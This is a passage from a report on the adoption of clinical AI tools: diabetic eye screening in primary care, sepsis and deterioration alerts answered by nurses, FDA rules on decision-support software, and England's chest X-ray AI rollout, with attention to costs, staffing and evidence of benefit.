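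The staff did not object to AI, and most were comfortable giving results, though nearly all the results they gave were normal. A few worried about frightening a patient with an abnormal result. Staff wanted to know who would buy the camera for a permanent service, how the practice would be paid and when an ophthalmologist would take over. The one physician in the group warned against taking on new tasks "until we get more colleagues". These practices had volunteered, were paid for their time and got the software free, so other practices may be less willing.

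The photographs were often poor, although the interviews make the work sound easy. In Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues' *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), an ophthalmology clinic re-examined 183 of the patients. Two image-quality experts checked the original photographs, and 18.6% counted as ungradable, though the software had not rejected any of them. The trainers had taught staff to check the pictures themselves, but had also said the software would detect bad ones. Two of the 16 staff in the training study admitted they had not checked. One said, "I thought the machine would tell me if it wasn't satisfied with the image."

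RetinaLyze, the Danish software, found disease in 14 of the 19 photographs where the ophthalmologists saw it, or 73.7%. Two of the five it missed were among the ungradable pictures. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. RetinaLyze counts red spots on the retina, an older method than most current systems use, so these figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of LumineticsCore or EyeArt. They suggest, however, that an hour's training is too little when the software does not reliably reject bad photographs.

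The ophthalmology clinic noted other findings in 96 of the 183 patients, including 16 with cataract and five with glaucoma. The AI does not screen for these conditions, so the worker has to tell patients that a normal result does not replace a full eye examination.

An earlier field study, published by Beede and colleagues in 2020, found that nurses in Thai clinics had similar trouble with Google's system. According to Krogh and colleagues, some clinics took photographs in shared or fully lit rooms, which probably reduced image quality. Patients faced long waits, and technical faults led staff to depart from the protocol to care for patients.

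A later Thai study covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, with retina specialists checking its results. However, the AI rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*. Strict quality checks protect patients from false reassurance, but nurses have to retake more images and more patients whose eyes may be healthy have to see a specialist.

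### Do more patients get examined?

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial at a Johns Hopkins diabetes centre for young people in Baltimore, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). The trial assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to an immediate exam with LumineticsCore or to a referral to an eye doctor. The referral came with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and a handout on how to get one. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months.

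The 100% is partly due to the trial's design, because patients in the AI group had the exam at the visit where they enrolled. But the other group's low rate shows how many patients can miss the exam when a clinic sends them elsewhere for it, even with more encouragement than usual.

Of the 25 patients with a positive AI result, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but staff had only advised those patients to have a check, whereas the patients with a positive AI result had just been told they had a disease. A retina specialist also reviewed all the AI group's images, partly because the system was authorised only for adults. Based on that review, specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were wrong.

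A randomised trial in Rwanda measured the effect of an immediate result more fairly. All 275 patients had an AI result that indicated referral. Half were told immediately, and the others received referral advice only after a human had graded the images. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second went to the referral appointment. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gap in ACCESS. DRES-POCAI's planners also assumed a modest effect, a rise in completed exams from 59% to 69%.

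Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults whom primary care sites at Johns Hopkins had referred to its eye institute, 393 of them after an AI exam. African American patients made up 64.9% of the AI group and 44.4% of the rest. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) presents these percentages as patients' chances of getting a referral, but they appear to be the share of African American patients in each group.

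An association remained after the researchers adjusted for social and medical differences between the groups, but they call the analysis exploratory. Patients at clinics with the camera may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Neither this study nor ACCESS measured whether patients kept more of their sight. Michael Abràmoff, a co-author of both studies, is a director of and investor in Digital Diagnostics.

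### How often clinics use it

US clinics have been able to bill for AI eye exams for diabetes since January 2021 under CPT code 92229. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports on a *JAMA Ophthalmology* study of records from 62 health care organisations. The code appeared in 3,440 of 154,136 cases of diabetic eye imaging from 2021 to 2023, or 2.2%. Fewer than one in a thousand patients with diabetes had the AI exam, and use was flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023.

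Some reviews give a far higher figure for AI use. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, for example, states that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening. In the *JAMA Ophthalmology* study, however, 4.2% of patients had any of the tracked eye-imaging codes between 2019 and 2023, with or without AI, and the share with AI imaging was nearly fifty times smaller.

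The count has weaknesses. The 62 organisations are not a representative sample, and more than 80% of the patients who had AI imaging lived in the South, so a few busy health systems may account for much of the total. Clinics may also have billed some AI exams under another code, as happened with remote eye imaging. In 2019 the two codes meant for remote imaging paid about $16 and $37, so many practices used a general code for retinal photography that paid about $52, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*.

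More recent figures come mostly from the companies and give the number of sites, not exams. Digital Diagnostics told KFF Health News that about 600 US sites had its system, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* gives a later company figure of more than 1,000 clinics. Tarzana Treatment Centers, a Californian provider with several clinics, did about 700 exams in a year. If each of 1,000 sites did as many as that whole organisation, they would examine 700,000 people a year, less than 2% of the estimated 38 million Americans with diabetes.

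### Payment, computers and staff time

Money is the most common explanation for the low uptake. In 2021 Medicare had no national price for the code, so its regional contractors set their own. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* lists prices from $28.42 in Kentucky to $55 elsewhere. Medicare set a national rate for 2022. For 2023, Eyes On Eyecare gives the rate as $40.28, while Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* gives $45.75. KFF Health News cites a median of $127.81 for privately negotiated rates and a camera price of up to $20,000. The table below shows how many exams it would take to pay for a $20,000 camera at each rate, excluding staff and software costs.

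| Payment per exam | Source | Exams needed to cover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $28.42 (Medicare, Kentucky, 2021) | American Academy of Ophthalmology | 704 |
| $40.28 (Medicare, national, 2023) | Eyes On Eyecare | 497 |
| $45.75 (Medicare, national, 2023) | Manatt | 438 |
| $127.81 (private insurers, median) | KFF Health News | 157 |

The number of patients matters much more than the disagreement over the 2023 rate. A practice that examines 100 Medicare patients a year would need more than four years to recover the price of the camera, and it would also pay a software fee that the companies do not disclose. A large health system can also earn money when its own specialists treat the patients who are referred. A manager at Nebraska Medicine told KFF Health News that these extra referrals help the camera "pay for itself". An independent primary care practice does not earn that income because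 it refers patients to specialists elsewhere.

*Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abràmoff and Lehmann, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling costs and benefits over five years. It compares AI with referral to an eye professional and with photographs that a human reads remotely. AI produced three times as many completed screenings as referral, but it was not always the best value. For a small primary care network willing to pay $400 per patient over the five years, human readers were the better choice at sites screening up to 2,282 patients. If the network was willing to pay $1,500, AI became the better choice from 885 patients. For a large health system willing to pay $800, referral was the best value at every patient volume tested. The results that go against the AI exam are especially credible because Abràmoff has a financial interest in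 it.

Cheaper equipment could change these results. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes LumineticsGo, a newer Digital Diagnostics system that uses a lower-cost handheld camera and needs only one picture per eye.

The low payment rate does not fully explain why use of the AI code barely changed between 2021 and 2023. In 2023 the AI code paid more than the codes for photographs that a human reads remotely, which Eyes On Eyecare puts at $17.35 for staff review and $29.14 for physician interpretation. Yet use of those two codes nearly tripled over the same period. Software fees may have offset the higher payment, or clinics may have found it easier to expand a service they already had.

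Connecting the software to a hospital's computers is another obstacle. David Myung, who runs Stanford's eye-screening programme, told KFF Health News that getting the software through the health system's cybersecurity and IT processes took about a year. His staff also had to learn to take photographs that the AI could read. The IT work costs roughly the same whether a clinic examines 50 patients or 5,000, so small practices pay the most per patient. Connecting the software may be getting easier, since AEYE Health has announced a wider US rollout of a direct link to Epic, a widely used records system, according to Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*.

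Staff time is harder to price. If a US clinic needed the 10 to 20 minutes per exam that Danish practices set aside, ten exams would take a medical assistant roughly two to three hours. The payment goes to the practice, and two of the Danish staff thought some of it should go to the people doing the screening.

Professional opposition seems to have played little part. The American Academy of Ophthalmology, whose members might have lost routine examinations to the software, lobbied for Medicare to pay more for it. Ophthalmologists may have had less to fear than the anaesthesiologists who opposed Sedasys, because every positive AI result sends them a patient. The American Diabetes Association also supported autonomous AI exams in its 2020 standards of care, and the organisation that sets quality measures for US health plans agreed to count the exams towards those measures, as *A reimbursement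 framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes.

By 2022, the AI exam had authorisation, professional backing, a billing code and a national Medicare price, but its use did not rise the following year, so formal permission was not enough to increase adoption. Payment rates are also a policy decision, however, and a higher rate would probably lead more of the smaller clinics to use the exam. The figures also end in 2023, only two years after the code began, which may be too early to judge the exam, as it was with electronic records.

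The *JAMA Ophthalmology* figures also suggest that the main difficulty may be taking the photographs, whether a person or AI reads them. Remote imaging read by humans was very rare. Its two codes covered 2,135 and 5,232 patients over five years, out of nearly five million with diabetes. AI was not far behind, with 3,440 patients in three years.

England built the photography service first, through a national programme that began in 2003. The programme invites people with diabetes to have their retinas photographed, and trained staff grade the pictures. It screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, 82.7% of those eligible, according to the Retinal Physician review. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England. Researchers who tested eight AI products on the programme's images estimated that the best could take over about 77%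 of the human grading and the worst about 26%, though staff would still have to photograph every patient.

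## Nurses who answer AI warnings of sepsis and deterioration

Unlike the AI eye exam, which needs someone to take photographs, hospital warning software uses measurements that staff already enter in the patient's record. Most of the new work is responding when the software raises an alert, and several hospital systems have given that job to nurses.

Most of these systems are designed to predict either sepsis or deterioration. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Antibiotics and fluids can treat it, but it is hard to recognise early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports about 1.7 million US adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Deterioration is a broader term for any decline on an ordinary ward that leads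 to death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

### From patient record to alert

Developers build a warning model by fitting a formula that relates patients' measurements to their outcomes in past hospital stays. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that owns 21 hospitals, used 649,418 stays from 2010 to 2013. The patient deteriorated in about 3% of them. Its model, the Advance Alert Monitor, is a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs include laboratory tests, vital signs, alertness, other illnesses and time spent in hospital.

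Every hour, the software recalculates the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%, a threshold Kaiser chose. A lower threshold would identify more deteriorations but also produce more false alarms. At 8%, the model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and identifies 49% of deteriorations.

An alert helps a patient only if staff act on it. Someone has to notice it, read the record, examine the patient and decide whether the warning is right. A physician then has to order antibiotics, fluids or a transfer.

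### How many alerts a nurse must check

As with the eye exam, most positive results are false when few patients have the condition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers for a worked example. The researchers tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, the medical-records company, at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The researchers set the threshold at 60% sensitivity, counting only warnings that came before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, which gave a specificity of 83%.

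Out of 1,000 such patients, 41 would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 60% of them, or 24.6. It would also flag 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or 163. A nurse would therefore have to check 187.6 patients to find 24.6 true cases, which is 7.6 patients for each case. In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the number of flagged patients per true case is:

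1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / (*p* × *s*)

The table applies this formula to all four health systems at 60% sensitivity. The inputs are rounded, so the results are approximate.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Flagged per 1,000 patients | Flagged per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 188 | 7.6 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 151 | 3.9 |
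| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 79 | 3.8 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 50 | 4.6 |

The model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 17% in Michigan. As a result, MetroHealth had fewer false alarms per true case, even though its sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's. The same product can create very different amounts of work in different hospitals.

Michigan's data covered 32,642 hospital stays and emergency visits over 120 days. At the 60% threshold, the model would have flagged about 51 patients a day, of whom about seven would develop sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, the checks alone would take eight and a half hours a day. That is one nurse's full shift, but one nurse could not cover alerts that arrive at all hours.

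This calculation counts each patient only once. Epic's software produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can trigger many alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can temporarily silence repeat alerts. Duke University's system for detecting deterioration, for example, silences them for six hours after each page, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. This reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

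The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care if a blood count isn't available yet. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. When they are included, the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of sepsis patients.

### Kaiser's remote nurses

In 2013, Kaiser began with two pilot hospitals, where clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. For its other 19 hospitals, it hid the scores from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts when too many are false. Specially trained nurses monitored the alerts remotely instead.

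When a patient reached the threshold, a remote nurse reviewed the record and called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. Rapid-response nurses go to patients on ordinary wards who may be getting worse. Kaiser had them on duty day and night, with no regular patients of their own. The rapid-response nurse examined the patient following a set procedure and contacted the patient's physician, who could start emergency treatment, arrange a transfer to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then kept track of the patient and checked that the hospital had followed the procedure.

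*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) evaluated the programme in the 19 hospitals, which started it at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. The comparison group was patients who would have triggered an alert at a hospital where the programme had not yet started, including patients from the year before the first launch. The researchers calculated these patients' scores afterwards from their records.

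Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the programme had died, compared with 20.4% of the comparison group. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimated the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points. If the programme caused all of it, the hospitals avoided one death for every 26 patients who triggered an alert. Patients in the programme were also less likely to enter intensive care. Mortality was no higher among patients who did not trigger an alert, so there was no sign the alerts drew attention away from them.

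The result is impressive, but the study was not randomised, and the researchers found no clear differences in treatment that would explain the lower mortality. They therefore could not rule out a general change in hospital culture as the cause. They also cite a 2014 randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which a rapid-response team received automated alerts. Patients left hospital sooner, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not fall. That trial was much smaller, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

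The programme took nearly two and a half years to reach all 19 hospitals, even though Kaiser's leaders had already decided to adopt it and the hospitals all used the same records system. The limited availability of the teams who set up the programme and trained staff determined the order in which 16 of the hospitals received it.

Sharing the remote nurses also made the programme cheaper. During the study, about 34 patients a day reached the threshold for the first time across the 19 hospitals. A hospital on its own would have had to pay for round-the-clock monitoring to screen, on average, fewer than two of these patients a day. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that remote monitoring may not be feasible for many hospitals.

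### The unplanned work at Duke

Duke built its own tool, Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate the risk of sepsis in emergency department patients. Rapid-response nurses from the cardiac intensive care unit helped design the workflow and began using it on 5 November 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*. They reviewed the warnings and passed them on to emergency department physicians.

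A nurse from another unit was therefore telling emergency physicians which of their own patients might be in danger. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some physicians were indifferent or suspicious. When they asked why the software had flagged a patient, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, struggled to reply. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she said.

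*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls the nurses' response "repair work", meaning the effort to restore working relationships and routines that a new tool has disrupted. According to PS News (2023), one of the main disruptions was to the usual hierarchy between doctors and nurses. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules and developed new workflows that made the warnings more acceptable to physicians. The project's planners had intended the nurses' workload to be light and had not assigned anyone to win over physicians.

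This research describes the work but does not measure how long it took or whether patients benefited. For an early paper from the project, Elish (2018) collaborated with the team building the tool and drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Kaiser's nurses may have met similar resistance; the mortality study did not examine how physicians received their calls. But Kaiser had given them a set procedure and a bedside nurse who could report what was wrong with the patient, and a physician is more likely to act on falling blood pressure than on an unexplained score.

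### Alerts sent straight to clinicians

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. All four health systems in the 2026 study had used it to send alerts directly to clinicians. In 2021, Wong and other researchers published an independent test and found that the model performed poorly. Several later tests reached similar conclusions.

These tests typically report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. AUCs in external tests of Epic's first model have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input was probably one flaw. A physician who orders antibiotics often already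 suspects an infection, so some of the alerts probably gave clinicians no new information.

Clinicians can also ignore alerts from a simple, well-established score. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated National Early Warning Score, a points system that staff had traditionally calculated by hand. The automated score did not reduce deaths or intensive care admissions. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. Armando Bedoya later worked on Sepsis Watch and co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019).

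Blaming nurses for this would be unfair. In the 2026 study, which compared the two Epic models at 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version developed sepsis. A nurse who has checked ten flagged patients and found one case of sepsis, while caring for several other patients, has good reason to give the next alert a low priority.

The second version, released in 2022, is better. It uses many decision trees instead of a weighted sum, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When it was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. Clinicians could use that time to treat patients earlier, but the study did not measure whether they did or whether fewer patients died. The study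 also relied on clinicians' orders to identify sepsis, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the model look more accurate.

The better model still needs local staff to set it up. The alert threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, and they suggest team huddles or bedside checks by nurses to sort true alerts from false ones. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

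### Rapid-response teams in New Jersey

A 2026 study from RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey tested sending alerts directly to rapid-response teams, without remote nurses to screen them. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the health system used the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines 31 items from the record into a score every 15 minutes. A committee began testing the index at the system's main hospital in February 2023 and adjusted the alerts because they fired too often. The committee decided to notify the rapid-response team rather than the bedside nurse or the attending physician, Becker's Hospital Review reported. A score of 60 or higher now sends a message to the team's mobile devices.

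The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier* reports that deaths in hospital among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for differences in patients' risk, so part of the apparent improvement came from a change in the patients.

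The share of high-risk stays in which staff called the rapid-response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The teams therefore made nearly 50% more visits to these patients, although most still did not get one.

Those additional visits are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. After adjustment, about 3.3 fewer of every 100 high-risk patients died, and the teams saw about 12 more of every 100. If only the additional visits mattered, they would have saved about one in four of the additional patients seen, which seems too many. Some patients may have benefited because the team arrived sooner. The researchers also credit staff education and greater awareness of deterioration. Comparing patients before and after a broad programme cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of everything else that changed, so Pennic overstates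 the result in writing that the study "proved" the alerts reduced mortality.

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes another favourable non-randomised study, published in 2024. Patients whose care teams received real-time alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and less likely to die. Together, these results make it fairly likely that deterioration alerts help when a prepared team responds to them. They do not show how much of the benefit a hospital could get by improving its rapid-response team without buying the software.

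### When the FDA treats a warning as a device

All of these tools advise a clinician, so they are decision support in the ordinary sense. US law exempts only some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets it. Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

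- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, such as a single laboratory result, or general medical information such as a clinical guideline.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional, which includes nurses, and does not direct their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

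FDA guidance counts software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional as a medical device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. The guidance also lists software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration as a device. The FDA reasons that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to consider other information.

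The January guidance relaxed the rules for software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change does little to help warning systems. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials contrasted two versions of a tool for predicting heart attacks and similar events. The agency would not enforce the rules for a version that estimates a patient's future risk in general, but would still oversee one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It would probably also oversee Kaiser's 12-hour forecast.

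This is difficult for the tools' developers because the need for staff to act quickly makes a sepsis warning useful and is also why the FDA wants to regulate it. A remote nurse who reads the record before anyone acts provides some of the independent review that the FDA wants. However, the guidance classifies software by its intended use, so a hospital's staffing would not necessarily change the classification.

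### Formal rules or staffing?

Formal rules do not appear to have kept these tools out of hospitals. Epic's first model reached hundreds of hospitals soon after 2018, and its second was in use at 731 before the FDA issued the 2026 guidance. The guidance is not binding, but the law it interprets is. Stricter enforcement could slow future products, but if it had come earlier, it might also have required better evidence before so many hospitals installed the first model. Scope-of-practice rules were not much of an obstacle either, since nurses already assessed patients and called physicians, and physicians still made the treatment decisions.

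Installing the software is much easier than finding staff to respond to its alerts. A hospital that already uses Epic's record system can turn on a sepsis model without having a nurse free to check the alerts, so the number of hospitals with the software overstates how many use it well. Kaiser's slow rollout and the years of preparation at RWJBarnabas suggest that staffing and training limited effective use more than regulation did. But the evidence comes from large organisations, and smaller hospitals probably have less spare staff time.

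Suchi Saria also gives weight to what happens after a model is built. NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* lists testing in live use, fitting the tool into the workflow, adoption by physicians, monitoring and financial sustainability as the factors that determine whether clinical AI reaches patients. Saria has a commercial interest because she founded Bayesian Health, which sells warning software, but her list is consistent with what happened at Kaiser and Duke.

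Nurses have mixed views on answering AI warnings. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, sees promise in sepsis models. He told Hagland (2026), in the interview *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, about an example patient whose heart rate rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm might sound only at 125, while a model could combine the earlier rise with a slight fever and an old wound infection in the record. But he worried that developers build tools without consulting nurses, and that a new tool may add to nurses' work without solving their problem.

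*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the research and advocacy group AI Now Institute, draws on focus groups with nurses and covers hospital AI in general. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. Nurses' unions have raised the same complaint. A nurse could be blamed for dismissing a sepsis alert that proves correct, or lose time with other patients by following up a false one.

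Goettl advises hospitals to include working bedside nurses when they design the system. He argues that nurses who specialise in computing can explain how an alert travels through the record, but that designers also need triage nurses, who know what happens when an alert arrives while they are assessing another patient.

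## Chest X-ray AI in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) can fund the same kind of AI in many hospitals at once, without waiting for a billing code or an insurer, whereas American hospitals decide individually whether to adopt it. In June 2023 NHS England, the public body that oversees the service, announced the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund. It paid for software that analyses chest X-rays and chest CT scans (detailed cross-sectional X-ray images), mainly to detect lung cancer earlier and speed up reporting. Sixty-six of England's 124 acute trusts, which run its general hospitals, took part through 12 regional imaging networks. The funding averaged about £320,000 per participating trust.

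A team led by University College London evaluated the programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025). The team studied ten of the networks and looked more closely at six trusts in three of them. They carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Most interviewees were running the projects, so the study may have missed staff who disliked the idea.

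### What the software does with an X-ray

The radiographer who takes the X-ray uploads it to the hospital's picture archive, where the software analyses it. If the software finds something suspicious, it can move the image up the queue for reading, mark the suspicious area and give a confidence level. A radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) or a specially trained radiographer then reads the image and reaches a decision before looking at the software's findings. The software is used as decision support, so the human reading takes precedence if the two disagree.

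Nine of the ten networks chose software for X-rays and one chose software for CT, according to the team's later report, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). Nine networks used the software to look for signs of cancer, and eight used it to prioritise images for review. Five also used it to check for misplaced feeding or breathing tubes, which appealed to trusts where such errors had been common.

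### Ten months late

NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and the trusts to start using the software in December. The first trusts started in spring 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using it, and by June 2025, 43 were. *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools* (Tanner, 2025) reported that the other 23 were still not using it about 18 months after the contracts were due.

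The table shows the dates for the three networks that the researchers studied most closely.

| Network | Contract signed | Months late | First use in a trust | Months from contract to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 | September 2024 | 6 |
| B | May 2024 | 6 | July 2024 | 2 |
| C | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 4 |

The plan allowed one month between contract and first use. On average, first use came nearly ten months late, and late contracts account for about two-thirds of that delay. Work inside the trusts caused a larger share of the delay at the trusts that started last, since networks A and B were still adding trusts in December 2024.

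The rollout was late partly because its schedule was unrealistic. NHS England allowed about six months for dozens of trusts to choose, buy and install a product, whereas Stanford needed about a year to get its eye-exam software through one health system's IT and security checks.

### Where the time went

Suppliers had to show that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cyber security before they could bid, so device authorisation was not the problem. Each network then assembled a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and others to choose among the four to nine bids it received. Some panel members doubted their ability to tell the products apart, and several complained that the documents were long and too technical. Only two of the sixteen suppliers that bid across the ten networks won.

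Every network then heard from losing suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so some chose one trust to lead and others left each trust to handle its own contract. This step added several weeks. The procurement rules, which protect public money and fair competition, gave the most work to panels with little experience of buying AI.

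Each trust also had to approve the software's use of patient data and its clinical safety. Staff wrote hazard logs and instructions for using the AI, then submitted them to committees, some of which met infrequently. Many trusts would not or could not accept another trust's forms, so staff repeated much of the paperwork. One trust saved time by having its clinical safety officer assess the hazards at an extended project meeting. The checks protect patients, but much of the repetition came from local habits that trusts could change without weakening the checks.

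Old and incompatible computer systems also slowed installation. The software has to exchange data with the picture archive and with the system that holds requests and reports. Trusts had bought these systems from different suppliers, so technicians often had to redo the connection at each trust. One network had already standardised its systems and could do much of the work once. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a shared archive, which delayed this tool but should make the next one easier to install. Some trusts then ran the software in "shadow mode", where it analysed new images but nobody used the results.

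Staff who were already busy had to do all this work, partly during the winter, when hospitals are under most pressure. Doubts about the software's value mattered less. Some senior clinicians worried about AI making decisions and about who would be responsible for a missed disease, and Ramsay and colleagues note that the training did not address these concerns. But the study covered only trusts that had joined a funded programme, so it could not show how many others stayed out because they doubted the benefit.

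### Project managers and "super users"

The programme created a good deal of administrative work, such as arranging meetings, chasing approvals, keeping a list of risks and coordinating the supplier with the hospital's technicians. Some trusts had a dedicated project manager for this, whom interviewees considered invaluable. Elsewhere, clinical staff did the work on top of their usual jobs, or network staff tried to cover several trusts. Six networks also stressed the need for a clinical champion who understood both AI and the local hospital and could get colleagues to cooperate.

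The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers about the second phase of their work, reports that trusts often moved data managers, IT specialists or even clinicians into project management. Their lack of experience delayed the launch in some cases. The recorded costs of introducing the software were modest for a radiology department, but the records had gaps, and for a department short of clinicians, losing one to project management may be a bigger problem than the expense.

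Eight networks trained "super users", who then taught their colleagues. In sessions the researchers observed, the supplier's staff demonstrated the software and showed how to record agreement with its findings. They stressed that readers must finish their own assessment first. One hospital could not restrict the AI results to trained staff because its imaging system did not control access for individual users, so it decided to keep a log of who in the diagnostics department had completed the training. Staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where the system has more users and they change more often.

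According to Phillips, in *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, the Royal Surrey trust began using the software in September 2024 for patients referred by general practitioners (GPs) and added the emergency department in March 2025.

Data analysts also had extra work, because trusts had to report how their service performed before the AI arrived. NHS England would not release the money without these figures. Seven networks struggled to supply them quickly, often because the data was held in separate systems. The second phase of the evaluation found that many trusts were still poorly equipped to measure what the software did.

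### Faster reports, but not faster diagnosis

The best evidence on using AI to sort the X-ray queue comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The software analysed images every day but moved suspicious ones up the queue only on randomly chosen days.

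| Median time from X-ray to | Sorting off | Sorting on |
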